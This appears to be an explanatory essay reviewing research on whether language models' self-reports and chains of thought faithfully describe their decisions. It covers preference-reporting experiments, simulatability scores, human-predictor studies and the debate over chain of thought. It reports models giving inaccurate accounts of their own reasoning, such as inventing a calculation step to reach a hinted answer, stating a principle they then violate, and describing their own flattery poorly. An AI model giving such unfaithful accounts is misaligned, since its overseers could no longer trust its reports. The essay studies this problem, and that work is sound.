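Someone who says they chose an apartment for its natural light will often be right simply because most people like light. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do better than guessing from common preferences, by giving two models preferences that common sense could not predict.

1. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, they drew a random weight between −100 and 100.
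2. A program worked out which of two options each character would choose. It multiplied the value of each attribute, on a common scale, by its weight, added up the results and picked the option with the higher total.
3. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 of these choices per character, or 5,000 in all. The examples contained the options and the choice but never the weights.
4. Each model then chose between 50 new pairs of options for each character, with a separate conversation for each choice. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to these choices to estimate the weights the model was using.
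5. In other conversations, they presented a pair of options and asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it state a choice. They averaged its answers over ten such requests per character.

In step 2, the total for an option *o* is

$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

where *ω*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of attribute *i* and *o*<sub>i</sub> is the option's value on it. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 20 for floor area, and two condos are otherwise identical. He will then accept the higher ceiling only if the difference in floor area is more than four times the difference in height on the common scale.

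The models learned the preferences well. The weights they used had a correlation of 0.84 with the assigned weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Their reports of the weights they used were partly accurate, with correlations of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4o, the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights used.

Common sense can't explain this result, because Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, because they made the choices and reported the weights in separate conversations. The training might not have fully replaced the models' original preferences, which common sense could help predict, so Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models. Those answers correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models used.

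The researchers then gave the trained models the correct weights for half the characters as examples of accurate reporting, and tested them on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, they cite about 0.80 as the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights.

The models' reports also became more accurate for 100 new characters whose preferences they had not learned from examples. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could account for part of these correlations, because the models' assumptions about what a character would want were not random.

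Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models could inspect their decisions as they made them. Training a model to choose low ceilings may also have taught it to say that it prefers them. It matters more to the complaint company whether the result would carry over to its letters, and there are two reasons to doubt that it would. First, the question in step 5 asked for a weight for each of the five attributes, so the model could not leave one out as it can leave out tone. Second, a model has no obvious reason to hide a dislike of high ceilings. The models in *Strangers to Themselves* described their own behaviour, including flattery, much less accurately, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

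### Predicting a model from its explanations

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues tested models' explanations of their individual decisions, without training the models for the task. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions, a property called simulatability.

In one task, the researchers ask a model whether a patient has heart disease and have it explain its answer. They then choose a second patient from the same medical dataset who differs from the first in at most two recorded features, such as age and type of chest pain. Another model, the predictor, receives both patients' records and the first model's answer about the first patient. It predicts the first model's answer about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

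The test covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five models, some of which may be among the 18, served as predictors. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, and the other four covered income, bank marketing, employees who leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Most of the pairs consist of real records, which avoids the strange sentences that random insertions produce.

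The Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG, measures how much of the possible improvement the explanations deliver:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the share of predictions that are correct, with or without the explanation. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. They could have improved by at most 27.5 percentage points and improved by 9.55, so the NSG is 9.55/27.5, or about 35%. An NSG of 100% would mean the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means they made the predictions worse.

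All 18 models had a positive overall NSG, from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model that scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 (28.4%). Larger Qwen models scored higher than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. For the Qwen models, short explanations written for the user helped the predictors more than the raw chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

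The company can apply the same formula to its 100 letters about tone. Removing the abuse left 80 labels unchanged, so always predicting no change is correct for 80 letters. Suppose all nine citations of tone came from explanations of the unedited letters. Predicting a change only when the explanation cites tone is then correct for the 5 letters where tone was cited and mattered and the 76 where neither was true, or 81 in all. The NSG is (81 − 80)/(100 − 80), or 5%. The explanations would therefore barely help a reader predict how politeness would affect a label.

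Averages also varied widely between datasets. The mean NSG across models was 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma 3 models made predictions significantly worse, with Gemma 3 12B scoring −30.4%. In a smaller test with questions about social stereotypes, Qwen 3 32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%. The effect of rudeness on a complaint is arguably closer to these subjects than to diabetes, so the higher figures may not apply to the company's case.

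It seems more reassuring that, in the income task, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make explanations more likely to mislead the predictors. But this check would probably miss small effects. If a factor changes only a few decisions in a hundred, as ethnicity and religion did for some loan applications, an explanation that omits it will still lead to the right prediction nearly every time.

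### How much of the gain is self-knowledge

An explanation could improve predictions without containing any special information about the model that wrote it. Without explanations, the predictors overestimated how often the answer would change. For example, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change for 35.4% of the pairs in which the model it was predicting had given the same answer twice. With explanations, the rate fell to 18.2%. Mayne and colleagues count this as a real benefit because the explanations corrected errors. But almost any sensible argument for the original answer might have made the predictors less likely to predict a change.

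To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the NSG for both kinds of explanation, using the top three models from each family. The researchers calculated the advantage before rounding.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
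| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations led to more accurate predictions in every family, and each difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In one pair about employees, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that the first employee would soon leave their job. GPT-5.2 emphasised the person's short time at the company, while Claude cited low salary, junior position, age and education together. The second employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answer about the second employee from its own explanation, but all five got it wrong from Claude's.

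However, another model's explanation typically provided about 88% to 95% of the gain, so the predictors could have learned most of what they did from a different model given only the question and the answer. This makes sense for heart disease, where competent models probably rely on much the same medical knowledge.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that an outside observer lacks. Part of the advantage could come from a model's access to its earlier reasoning, but not for the Gemma 3 models, which don't write such reasoning. A model could also have an advantage without access to the decision it is explaining. If it gives unusual weight to job tenure when it makes predictions, it may do the same when asked what matters, and its explanation would then be more accurate than an outsider's.

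### What an average cannot guarantee

An operator usually wants to know whether to believe a particular explanation. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B.

In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although by that principle it should have driven straight on again.

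The explanation may not be the cause of every such failure. Some cases may just have been hard to predict, since the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation. The models' answers also vary between runs, so even a predictor that knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to every question would score only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations. This variation accounts for some of the failures, but not for the 42-point gap between those scores.

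If the company's model misled readers as often as GPT-5.2 did, about 6 of its 80 escalations would have a highly misleading explanation, and readers could not tell which ones from the text. The model's stated confidence helps a little in identifying them. Explanations raised the accuracy of predictions by 11.9 points when the models reported high confidence, 10.2 when they reported medium confidence and 4.5 when they reported low confidence, but they seldom chose "low". A model whose explanations are accurate on average could also be consistently wrong about one factor, such as tone.

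The models in these tests had no clear incentive to hide their reasons, and the researchers leave open whether the pattern would hold for a model that did. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, now have successors. These may not explain themselves any better, since the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

### What people gain from reading explanations

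All five predictors in that experiment were language models, not people such as a complaints manager. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without its explanation and then with it.

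With the explanations, the accuracy of people's predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The explanations raised people's average confidence much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

In the same study, language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. On average, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But on the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. An explanation that helps a language model make predictions may therefore help a human reader much less, and the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured may not apply to the company's staff.

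The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also settled the second question. A persuasive detail could mislead volunteers if it had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. One volunteer correctly predicted GPT-4's answer about police officers, then switched to the wrong prediction after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs.

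### The case against chain of thought

Barez and colleagues argue against treating chain of thought as an explanation, largely because a language model processes information along many paths at once, while a chain of thought presents one step after another. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model might at the same time recall the answer as a memorised fact, recognise it from the 8 times table and carry out the division. Its written steps will usually describe only one of these. If the other paths lead to the same answer, deleting the written step may not change the answer. Much of the evidence comes from small models, but Barez and colleagues argue that the mismatch probably persists in larger ones.

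Lindsey and colleagues traced a model's internal computation as it solved a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. In its written calculation, the model gave a cosine as 0.8, which led to 4. Tracing the computation showed that the model had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because it would give that answer. Removing the hint could have shown that it influenced the answer, but not that the model had invented a step to reach it. Like the addition example from Anthropic, this case shows that a model's account can misdescribe its computation, but not how often that happens.

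*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replies that an explanation has enough detail if an observer can use it to reproduce the model's prediction. It adds that a chain of thought could meet this standard without mentioning a hint. The standard is reasonable for ordinary use, but whether an explanation meets it depends on which predictions the observer has to reproduce. Explanations that cite injuries and legal threats might let an observer reproduce most of the labels on the company's original letters, but the observer would still have no warning about the 15 letters in which tone was an unstated factor.

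Barez and colleagues respond that even limited unfaithfulness is dangerous when people build on the explanations. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, based on excerpts from each. It classified 217 as relying on the chain of thought as an account of the model's computation, or on visible reasoning to show that a system was safe. These included 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

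The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and Noah Siegel co-wrote papers on both sides. Barez and colleagues want researchers to keep using chain of thought for communication and monitoring, but to test its faithfulness before treating it as an explanation. Mayne and colleagues accept that unfaithful explanations are common and argue only that people shouldn't discard explanations that contain useful information.

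They disagree more about how to test. Barez and colleagues recommend tests with misleading hints. Mayne and colleagues object that newer models follow such hints less often, so these tests will gradually become uninformative. That may be true of some hints, but the expert's opinion in *What Would Falsify It?* still had a large effect on models' choices in 2026.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats Šekrst's more basic objection that when a model learns to produce text alongside a process, people read the text as a report on that process, although nothing in the training justifies this. This is a good reason not to presume that explanations are accurate, but it can't show that they are inaccurate. In their first experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models only to make choices, and the models could still report their preferences moderately well.

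### Whether the tests themselves are sound

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that most existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models, because many of these tests edit the input and make assumptions that do not hold for such models.

A model's answers vary between runs, and trivial changes to the input can also alter them. According to the paper, removing a comma may be enough. The company's reruns and harmless edits account for both problems, though they can't guarantee that removing the abuse caused any particular label to change.

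The third problem is harder. Removing one part of an input reveals its importance only if the parts act independently and the model relies on the input. A model may still label a review as positive after every word that expresses sentiment is removed. Removing several factors at once can reveal some of the interactions between them. If the label stays the same after everything the explanation cites is removed, the explanation may be wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. But the label could also stay the same because the model guessed at what was missing, in which case its response to the edited text reveals little about how it handled the original.

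They also warn that edits written by a language model may contain patterns that another model can exploit. Using real records, as Mayne and colleagues mostly did, reduces that risk. The position paper mentions simulatability only in a footnote, on the grounds that simulatability is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so the paper does not fully answer the case for prediction tests.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would also judge explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. A doctor, for instance, could weigh a model's explanation as an argument against the clinical evidence, whether or not it describes how the model reached its diagnosis. But this standard does not help the company find out why the model escalated a letter, because a good argument for escalation may have had nothing to do with the model's choice of label. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that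 people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so even useful explanations still need to be tested.
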